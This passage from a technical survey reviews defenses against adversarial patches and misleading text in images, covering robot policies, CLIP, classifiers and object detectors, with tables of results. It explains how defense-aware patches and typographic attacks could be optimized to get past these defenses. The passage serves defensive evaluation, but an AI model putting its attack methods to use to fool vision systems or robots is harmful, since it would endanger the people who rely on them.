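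This may be one reason strong suppression does harm. In tests on π0.5, success under attack peaked at a λ between 0.2 and 0.3 and declined at higher values. The defense therefore weakens the feature rather than removing it completely.

The main tests used LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated robot tasks, with 500 attempts per setting. For each model, an attack called UADA optimized one universal patch to make the robot's movements deviate from the correct ones. The patch either appeared three or ten times per attempt, for ten frames each time, or stayed in view throughout.

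| Success rate | No patch | 3 appearances | 10 appearances | Always visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no defense | 54.4% | 46.8% | 26.0% | 12.4% |
| π0.5, suppression when the probe fires | 54.6% | 49.2% | 32.4% | 9.0% |
| π0.5, suppression always on | 35.2% | 9.4% | 16.2% | 7.4% |
| SmolVLA, no defense | 41.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| SmolVLA, suppression when the probe fires | 36.6% | 19.6% | 7.6% | 1.6% |
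| SmolVLA, suppression always on | 19.0% | 18.4% | 4.8% | 1.6% |

The defense works best on π0.5 when the patch appears ten times, recovering 6.4 of the 28.4 points lost to the patch. The other three gains under intermittent attack are between 1.0 and 2.4 points, which chance could easily produce with 500 attempts per figure. When Horiba and colleagues replaced the probe with perfect knowledge of when the patch was in view, success with ten appearances was 29.2%, lower than with the imperfect probe. This also suggests differences of about three points here may be noise.

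Suppressing the feature all the time lowered π0.5's success rate without a patch from 54.4% to 35.2%. The autoencoder learned its features from clean runs only, so the chosen feature probably represents something ordinary that the policy relies on and that the patch also activates. The probe limits this damage by restoring the feature when the patch is out of view. When the patch never left the view, the feature stayed suppressed, and suppression lowered success on both models.

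The largest gains came against an unoptimized patch, a picture of a robot gripper. Ten appearances of the patch cut π0.5's success to 4.4%, and suppression with a probe retrained for this patch raised success to 33.6%. Permanent suppression reduced success to zero. Perhaps the policy already has a feature for its own gripper, which the picture activates. Suppressing that feature would remove the false gripper, but suppressing it permanently would also hide the real one.

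The probe trained on the UADA patch fired on every frame with a patch of random noise, but on only 5.7% of frames with a white patch and 2.2% with a black one, so it may have learned to recognize busy texture. Horiba and colleagues tested only one universal patch per model, the same one they used to choose the feature and train the probe, so it is unknown whether the probe would detect a second optimized patch. They leave unseen attacks and physical robots to future work.

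### Using concepts to choose which pixels to blur

*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) works without an example patch by looking up the features that usually support the class the network has just predicted. It finds these features with CRAFT, an explanation method that collects images the network assigns to one class and approximates their activations as sums of a few directions, using no negative numbers. Each direction is a "concept", which for "church" might be a spire. CRAFT then ranks the concepts by how much of the variation in the network's output each one accounts for.

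At test time, the defense takes the top two concepts for the predicted class and maps where each is active in the image. It blurs the 5% of pixels with the highest values in each map, and the network classifies the image again. If a patch has caused the network to predict "church", the church concepts should be most active on the patch. On a photograph of a real church, the defense blurs part of the building.

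They tested this on ImageNette with a ResNet-50. The patched columns include only images on which the patch had fooled the undefended network.

| Defense | Clean | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concept-Based Masking* | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| *PatchCleanser* | 96.9% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to *PatchCleanser*. Mehrotra and colleagues ran it with three masks instead of six, so each mask had to cover more of the image. *PatchCleanser* also certifies images, which the concept method can't do.

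The amount of blur in Mehrotra and colleagues' method acts as an assumption about patch size, although they describe the method as independent of size. Two maps at 5% each can blur up to 10% of the image, more than three times the area of the largest patch they tested. When they blurred only 2% per map, accuracy fell to 61.9% against the smallest patches and 52.1% against the largest.

They made their patches to fool the undefended network and did not optimize any against the defense. They acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the concept activations. One way would be to spread the evidence for the wrong class over more than two concepts. Ordinary patches already seem to do this a little, since using one concept instead of two, with 10% blur per map, lowered accuracy against 1% patches from 95.6% to 92.0%.

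### Misleading text in images

Choosing the right feature is easier when the defender knows what the attack will look like. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Sticking a note with the word "tiger" on a dog can change CLIP's answer to "tiger". *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies such attacks on household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

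A written note that fools CLIP is small and printable, like an optimized patch, but it works through CLIP's ability to read, which is often useful and was learned in training. The attacker needs no access to the network and can choose only the words, typeface and position, whereas the maker of an optimized patch can tune every pixel to exploit whichever activation direction works best. A defender can also produce any number of example notes and find in advance which parts of the network respond to them.

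In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) removed features from a dictionary of 49,152 learned for CLIP's last layer. They selected features that were clearly more active on images with added text than on the originals, then added others that pointed in similar directions. Setting the resulting 495 features to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

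On three sets of images with misleading text, Joseph and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token before the class name, reached 73%, 66% and 83%. It did better on all but the second set, where it trailed by one point, or about one image out of 110. Combining the two methods gave 73%, 67% and 88%.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, switched off whole attention heads instead of learned features. They added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured, for each head, what share of the class token's attention to the image tiles went to the text. Starting with the head with the highest share, they tested heads in turn and stopped a head from writing to the class token if this improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They ended the search when accuracy on clean images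 had dropped by one point or ten heads in a row had not helped. In the smallest model, this switched off 8 of 144 heads.

They also checked that these heads cause the errors. In the highest-scoring head, the class token gave more attention to the tiles when text was present and more to itself when there was no text. Forcing the selected heads to attend to the class token weakened the attack, and forcing them to attend to the tiles strengthened it.

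The next table compares *Dyslexify* with a simpler method that finds text in the image and blurs it. The last two columns show how well CLIP picks the right word for an image of text, before and after *Dyslexify*.

| CLIP model | Misleading text, no defense | *Dyslexify* | Blurred text | Word reading before | Word reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% | 25.0% |
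| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% | 54.5% |

*Dyslexify* lowered accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes by less than one point, but it made every model much worse at reading. Blurring protected all five models better. Hufe and colleagues point out that blurring takes extra computation for every image, while switching off heads is a one-time change. Their method protects only the class token, so text can still influence vision-language models such as LLaVA, which also use the tile tokens.

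*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* suppresses text in an image by increasing the norms of its tokens. It moves CLIP's naturally occurring high-norm tokens to the tiles that contain the text, where they seem to displace the tiles' own content. Attacks that used text to mislead CLIP then succeeded 7.5% of the time instead of 50.5%, about the same as when the text's pixels were blanked out. The method requires knowing where the text is, but the result shows that a high-norm token doesn't necessarily pass on what its tile contains.

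Many of these test images show words on sticky notes. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) adds other kinds of text, including neon signs, street signs, engraved metal plates and watermarks. It finds the features to suppress with a sparse transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input.

It seems possible to test an attack designed to get past *Dyslexify*, although Hufe and colleagues say they can't because nobody can tune written words by following a gradient. An attacker could try many words, typefaces and positions and keep whichever works best against the defended model. *SceneTAP*, an attack that *Not What You Asked For* describes, already uses a language model to plan the wording and placement of text. An optimized patch doesn't need to contain words, so an attacker could tune one by following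 gradients through the heads that *Dyslexify* leaves on.

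## What happens when the attacker optimizes against the cap

An attacker who knows that a defense caps long vectors or masks active regions can search for a patch that still works. A reported accuracy is therefore more reliable the harder the researchers searched for such a patch.

### Three ways to test a defense

Let J(F, p) measure how well the patch p attacks the network F, for instance by the average log-probability of "toaster". Published tests use three objectives:

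- For a transferred patch, the attacker maximizes J(undefended network, p) and then tries the finished patch on the defended network.
- For a patch optimized through the defense, the attacker maximizes J(defended network, p), so the gradient passes through the clipping or masking steps.
- For a defense-aware patch, the attacker maximizes J − λA(p). Here A measures whatever the defense looks for, such as the total activation under the patch, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding it.

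Testing with transferred patches shows only whether old patches still work. Such tests did not reveal the weakness of clipping that Zhang, Hu and colleagues found by optimizing large patches with the clipping in place.

FNC changes the network's output, so J(defended network, p) already includes the effect of clipping on a patch. An alarm doesn't affect J, so an attack that maximizes only J isn't optimized to avoid setting one off. A fair test of an alarm therefore needs the extra term.

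### What a perfect cap leaves open

Even if FNC kept every vector in the last feature map within the limit, a patch could still succeed. Its vectors could point more directly at the target class, there could be more of them, or the rest of the image could give little evidence for the true class.

An invented example, with numbers and arithmetic that are not from Yu and colleagues, shows how these trade off. A map has 49 locations. The clean vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.3 with the true class's weight vector and 0 with the target's. The patched vectors have length 1.1. Both weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A patched vector helps the attacker most when it points halfway between the target's weight vector and the reverse of the true class's. It then adds 1.1 × √2, or about 1.56 points, to the target's score relative to the true class's.

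Four such vectors add 6.2 points to the target class, while the other 45 add 45 × 0.3 = 13.5 to the true class, so the patch fails. With ten such vectors, the target class gets 15.6 points and the true class gets 39 × 0.3 = 11.7, so the patch succeeds even though no vector in the map is more than 10% longer than a clean one.

In general, k patched vectors win when

1.1 · a · k > c · (49 − k)

where c is the cosine of the clean vectors with the true class, and a is a patched vector's cosine with the target minus its cosine with the true class. The table gives the smallest k that is enough.

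| Clean cosine c | a = √2 (ideal) | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 11 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 16 | 24 |

By the earlier estimate, a patch covering 5% of the image affects the equivalent of about 16 of ResNet-50's 49 locations. With c at 0.3, 16 capped vectors would outweigh the clean ones if a were only 0.57, about 40% of its maximum. Yet such patches failed on most images in the tests by Yu and colleagues. Either real patches align worse than that, or fewer of their vectors reach the cap, or clean vectors align better than 0.3. Yu and colleagues don't report measurements of either cosine.

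The defense has a sound basis if the network itself prevents a small patch from steering its vectors well. But the patches may align poorly only because the optimizer stopped early, in which case a longer search would find better ones.

An attacker can also gain from weak evidence for the true class, which may be why clipping failed on the photograph of chocolate sauce. This happens when the object's feature vectors are short and the background's are not. If all the vectors were short, the attacker wouldn't benefit, because the cap would be lower too.

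Suppose the object covers 20 locations with a cosine of 0.675, which again totals 13.5 points, and the background contributes nothing. An ideally aligned patch on the background needs nine locations. If the object's vectors shrink to half their length, its evidence drops to 6.75 points, but the cap falls only from 1.1 to about 0.85 because the background keeps the mean up. The patch then needs only six locations.

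### Longer patches and patches for one image

Yu and colleagues tested the clipped ResNet-50 against harder patches, each covering 5% of the image. They optimized all of the patches through the defense with the LaVAN objective.

| Patch | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|
| Universal, square | 58.3% |
| Universal, twice as wide as high | 58.1% |
| Universal, four times as wide as high | 55.4% |
| Made for a single image, for any position | 50.6% |

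At this size, a long patch spreads the change only slightly further than a square one. If a Gaussian decay gives a square patch a spread of 16 locations, it gives the 4-to-1 patch about 17.5 (again a rough calculation, not a measurement by Yu and colleagues). Most of the spread comes from the network's blurring, which is the same for both shapes.

The 7.7-point drop understates how much worse the defense does against single-image patches. The clipped network classifies 72.4% of clean images correctly. The universal patch makes it misclassify about 19% of those images, and the single-image patch about 30%, roughly one and a half times as many. The example with capped vectors suggests a possible reason. A patch made for one image can align its vectors against that image's true class and background, while a universal patch needs a direction that works on average across images.

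Even this attack was weaker than it could have been, because the patch had to work at any position. An attacker who knows the image can usually choose the position too, and would probably put the patch over the object. The attack also aimed at one fixed class, whereas a real attacker could pick the easiest wrong class for each image. The results don't show how far accuracy would fall if the attacker optimized the patch for a single image and also chose its position and target class, but it would probably fall below 50.6%.

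### Whether the search was strong enough

FNC weakens the gradient that the attacker follows. By the formula for the layer's derivative, when a vector is 1.5 times as long as the cap, the layer passes back at most two thirds of the gradient. In a ResNet-50, the gradient crosses 16 FNC layers between the output and the pixels. If each layer passed back two thirds and nothing between them made up for the loss, about 1/660 of the gradient would reach the pixels. The real loss is probably smaller, because the convolutions between the layers can amplify gradients just as they amplify activations.

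Whether a smaller gradient hurts the attack depends on the optimizer. Some optimizers change each pixel by a fixed multiple of the gradient. With a gradient hundreds of times smaller, they would barely change the patch in the planned number of steps, and the network would look robust because the search was slow. A uniform reduction wouldn't affect optimizers that use only the sign of the gradient or rescale it to a standard size.

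The reduction varies between images, however. When the attacker averages gradients over many images, those with the longest patched vectors lose the most gradient, so they have less influence on how the patch changes. Rescaling the average can't restore their relative influence.

Yu and colleagues do not give the attack's number of steps, learning rate or number of restarts in their main text. They take the weaker gradient at the patch as a sign that clipping suppresses the patch, and they may well be right. But a weak gradient would also appear if the attack were making little progress on a patch that could still be improved.

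Some evidence suggests the attack wasn't hopelessly weak. FNC is differentiable, so the attack used its true gradient. The Brown and LaVAN objectives also led to accuracies within 0.6 points of each other on all three ImageNet networks, though both send their gradients through the same clipping layers, so they would share any weakness this causes. The printed clothes of Zhang, Hu and colleagues are stronger evidence, because they show that gradients through clipping can find very effective patterns when the pattern is large enough.

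Ruling out a weak search on small patches would take a few extra experiments. The attacker could keep optimizing until doubling the number of steps no longer lowers accuracy, and repeat the search from several random starts. The attacker could also begin with a loose cap, which leaves the gradient nearly intact, and tighten it gradually while optimizing. If transferred patches did more damage than patches optimized through the defense, the search would have missed stronger patches.

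A penalty on long vectors could help as well, though not for stealth, since FNC raises no alarm. With fᵢ for the vector at location i, m for the mean norm and α for the clipping parameter, the attacker would maximize

J − λ · [sum over locations and layers of max(0, |fᵢ| − α · m)]

An attacker can keep the patched vectors at or just under the cap, where the clipping layer passes the whole gradient. Yu and colleagues report no attack of this kind. This approach would help even more against FNS-G, the successor that appears to weaken long vectors along a bell curve. Far above the threshold, its output is close to zero and barely changes, so an optimizer that starts there gets almost no gradient to follow.

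### Keeping the total activation normal

Penalties have mattered more in tests of detectors. FPDA, which adds up the activations in one layer, fails against them. Rossolini and colleagues write that their earlier work showed this approach to be ineffective against defense-aware attacks, but they don't repeat the figures.

A small example shows how such an attack could succeed. Suppose a layer has three channels, and only the third counts toward "toaster". An ordinary location has activations (5, 5, 5), which add up to 15 and give toaster 5 points. A patch that produces (0, 0, 15) has the same total but gives toaster 15 points. The detector would not flag the patch, because the total is unchanged. FNC might catch it, since the norm rises from 8.7 to 15.

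Han and colleagues obtained a much better result with the idea behind ScaleCert. They tested a simple detector that slides a window over the first layer's map and reports a patch when more than 90% of the most active locations fall inside the window. The defense-aware attacker minimized

−log Pr(toaster) + λ · sum(w₀ ∗ x′)

where w₀ ∗ x′ stands for the outputs of the first layer's filters on the patched image. As λ rose from 0 to 0.01, the detection rate fell to 82.1%, but the attack's success rate fell to 7.9%. Han and colleagues conclude that a patch can't be both effective and inconspicuous in the first layer.

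At λ = 0.01, the conclusion holds comfortably, because a patch has to fool the network and escape the detector on the same image, which can happen on at most 7.9% of images. At smaller values of λ the conclusion is less clear, because two separate rates don't show how often a patch does both. The 82.1% also includes clean images that the detector correctly didn't flag. If half of the test images were clean and the detector got all of those right, it would have found only 64% of the patches.

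The penalty itself may be too crude. As printed, it adds up the filters' raw outputs, including negative ones, so it is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values. If the penalty has a large enough weight, the optimizer pushes every colour value in the patch to its minimum or maximum, whichever lowers the sum. This could ruin the patch even if a better-designed one might have worked with low activations. A fairer penalty would count only activations above the range found on clean images.

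Yu and colleagues found that the change under the patch was unremarkable in early layers and grew with depth, which is another reason to suspect that a quieter patch exists. None of this affects ScaleCert's certificate, which doesn't depend on any particular attack.

### Attacks on Z-Mask

Rossolini and colleagues put Z-Mask through three defense-aware tests. In the mildest, the attacker minimizes

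(1 − w) · (over-activation) + w · (attack loss)

on the undefended network, where over-activation is the average z-score under the patch in the early layers. At w = 1 this is an ordinary attack, and lower values give quieter and weaker patches. They made one large patch for each w from 0.1 to 1. On the segmentation networks ICNet and DDRNet, Z-Mask detected the patches that still did harm better than HyperNeuron and FPDA did, and its masks preserved more accuracy than those of MaskNet or Local Gradients Smoothing at every w.

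Z-Mask had an advantage in this test because Rossolini and colleagues had tuned its thresholds on patches made with the same formula, with w at 0.5 or higher. The penalty can also miss abnormal activations, because it averages each channel's z-scores over the whole patch before taking the absolute value. A patch with high activations on its left half and equally low ones on its right half therefore incurs no penalty, though Z-Mask's smaller averaging windows would still detect both halves.

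The other two attacks target Z-Mask itself. Adv-Mask replaces the over-activation term with one that rewards errors in the soft mask, such as uncovering the patch or covering patch-free parts of the scene. Adv-Flag rewards pushing the detection score below its threshold, so that Z-Mask applies no mask. Rossolini and colleagues tried 11 weights between 0 and 1 for each attack.

On DDRNet, neither attack lowered the score more than ordinary patches had, and the largest ordinary patch left it at 69.1%. Patches that went completely undetected did no harm. The results on ICNet were similar. The attack on the mask did more damage to MaskNet on DDRNet at some weights, which is reassuring because it shows that the attack can hurt a defense. Both defenses held up on Faster R-CNN, so that test doesn't show whether the attack can hurt a defense there.

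These tests are better than most defenses in this area have had, but the attacks could be stronger. To save time, Rossolini and colleagues optimized the defense-aware patches for 50 passes through 100 training images, compared with 150 passes for the ordinary patches, even though the defense-aware patches had to fool the mask as well as the network. The attack loss also uses the network's output on the unmasked image, so the attacker optimizes fooling the network and fooling the mask as separate goals, and never optimizes the network's final output after masking. Replacing the hard mask with the soft one would make the whole pipeline differentiable, and the optimizer could then search for patches that do harm even when Z-Mask partly covers them.

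The tested weights could also miss the most dangerous patch. If patches are never detected at w = 0.3 and always detected at w = 0.4, for example, the most dangerous one may lie between those weights, just under the detection threshold. An attacker could search for it directly by penalizing the detection score only when it exceeds the threshold.

### Why several layers might help

Rossolini and colleagues attribute part of Z-Mask's resilience to its use of several layers, which they say limits what an attack can do. The three-channel example shows why this could be true. The patch that turned (5, 5, 5) into (0, 0, 15) kept the first layer's total normal, but it gives the next layer's filters a very unusual input, and their activations may be unusual too. A detector that checks both layers could then catch the patch. To evade it, the attacker would need a patch that looks normal to the detector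 in both layers and still changes the answer, and fewer patches meet all three conditions.

How much this helps depends on how the defense combines the layers. Z-Mask covers a region only if it stands out on both of its maps, though high activations in a single layer are enough to mark the region on either map. The attacker therefore needs to keep activations low only in the layers behind one map. For DDRNet, the deep map uses just two layers, so suppressing activations in those two should be enough. Based on the results above, even that seems to make the patch ineffective.

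FNC, by contrast, caps vector length at each layer independently, so an attacker can't evade it by keeping one layer's activations small. The attacker can still use vectors of permitted length at every layer.

### An independent benchmark

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defenses, including Z-Mask, on 11 detectors. Its dataset contains 94,000 images, made by pasting 94 types of patch from 13 attack methods onto photographs. Most of the results are for patches that hide people. The attacker knew the detector but ignored the defense, so these are transferred patches.

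The table shows the average precision for people, in percent, of some of the detectors. Z-Mask's lowest score is against its most damaging patch.

| Detector | No defense | Z-Mask, mean | Z-Mask, lowest | Local Gradients Smoothing, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 28.4 | 77.3 | 62.8 | 85.1 |
| YOLOv7 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 61.8 | 72.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.4 | 62.3 | 44.9 | 80.6 |
| RetinaNet | 25.8 | 51.0 | 24.8 | 75.8 |
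| DDETR | 4.6 | 30.7 | 6.4 | 58.5 |
| All 11 detectors | 30.7 | 56.7 | 6.4 | 71.6 |

Z-Mask helps on average, but it ranked eighth of the nine defenses in this comparison, which left out the two certified ones. The best, NutNet, averaged 76.5. Z-Mask did worst on DDETR, a detector with transformer layers, perhaps because Rossolini and colleagues designed it for convolutional networks. They also chose the layers to monitor by hand for each network, and a poor choice for a new detector could make the defense much less effective. These reasons can't fully explain the low ranking, since Z-Mask also trailed on Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, which they had used themselves.

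Another possible cause is the type of attack. A patch that hides a person needn't produce strong activations, and if it doesn't, Z-Mask would have little to detect, even though nobody designed the patch to evade it.

Adding patches reduced the detector's precision only moderately. In the T-SEA attack on Faster R-CNN, using three patches instead of one lowered average precision from 69.3% to 62.2% with Z-Mask and from 43.7% to 36.5% without it. The loss is about 7 points either way, so the additional patches don't seem to make Z-Mask less effective. Zheng and colleagues found that the defenses generally located larger patches more accurately but protected the detector less well against them.

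They then attacked the defenses with full knowledge of how each works, and bypassed many of them. Local Gradients Smoothing, well ahead of Z-Mask in the table, was among the easier ones to bypass, because an attacker can optimize for a smoother patch. Yu and colleagues had found the same weakness on classifiers. Z-Mask was more robust, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the fact that an attacker who reduces over-activation also weakens the patch. Rossolini and colleagues explain their own test results the same way.

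The benchmark's reasons for calling a defense robust are not equally convincing. PAD, which scored nearly as high as NutNet, also withstood these attacks. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its large segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to optimize, but a future attacker might overcome this. Their reason for Z-Mask is better because it concerns what a patch needs to work. But a patch that hides people may not need over-activation, and Z-Mask's robustness matters less when ordinary patches already leave a detector at 57% on average.
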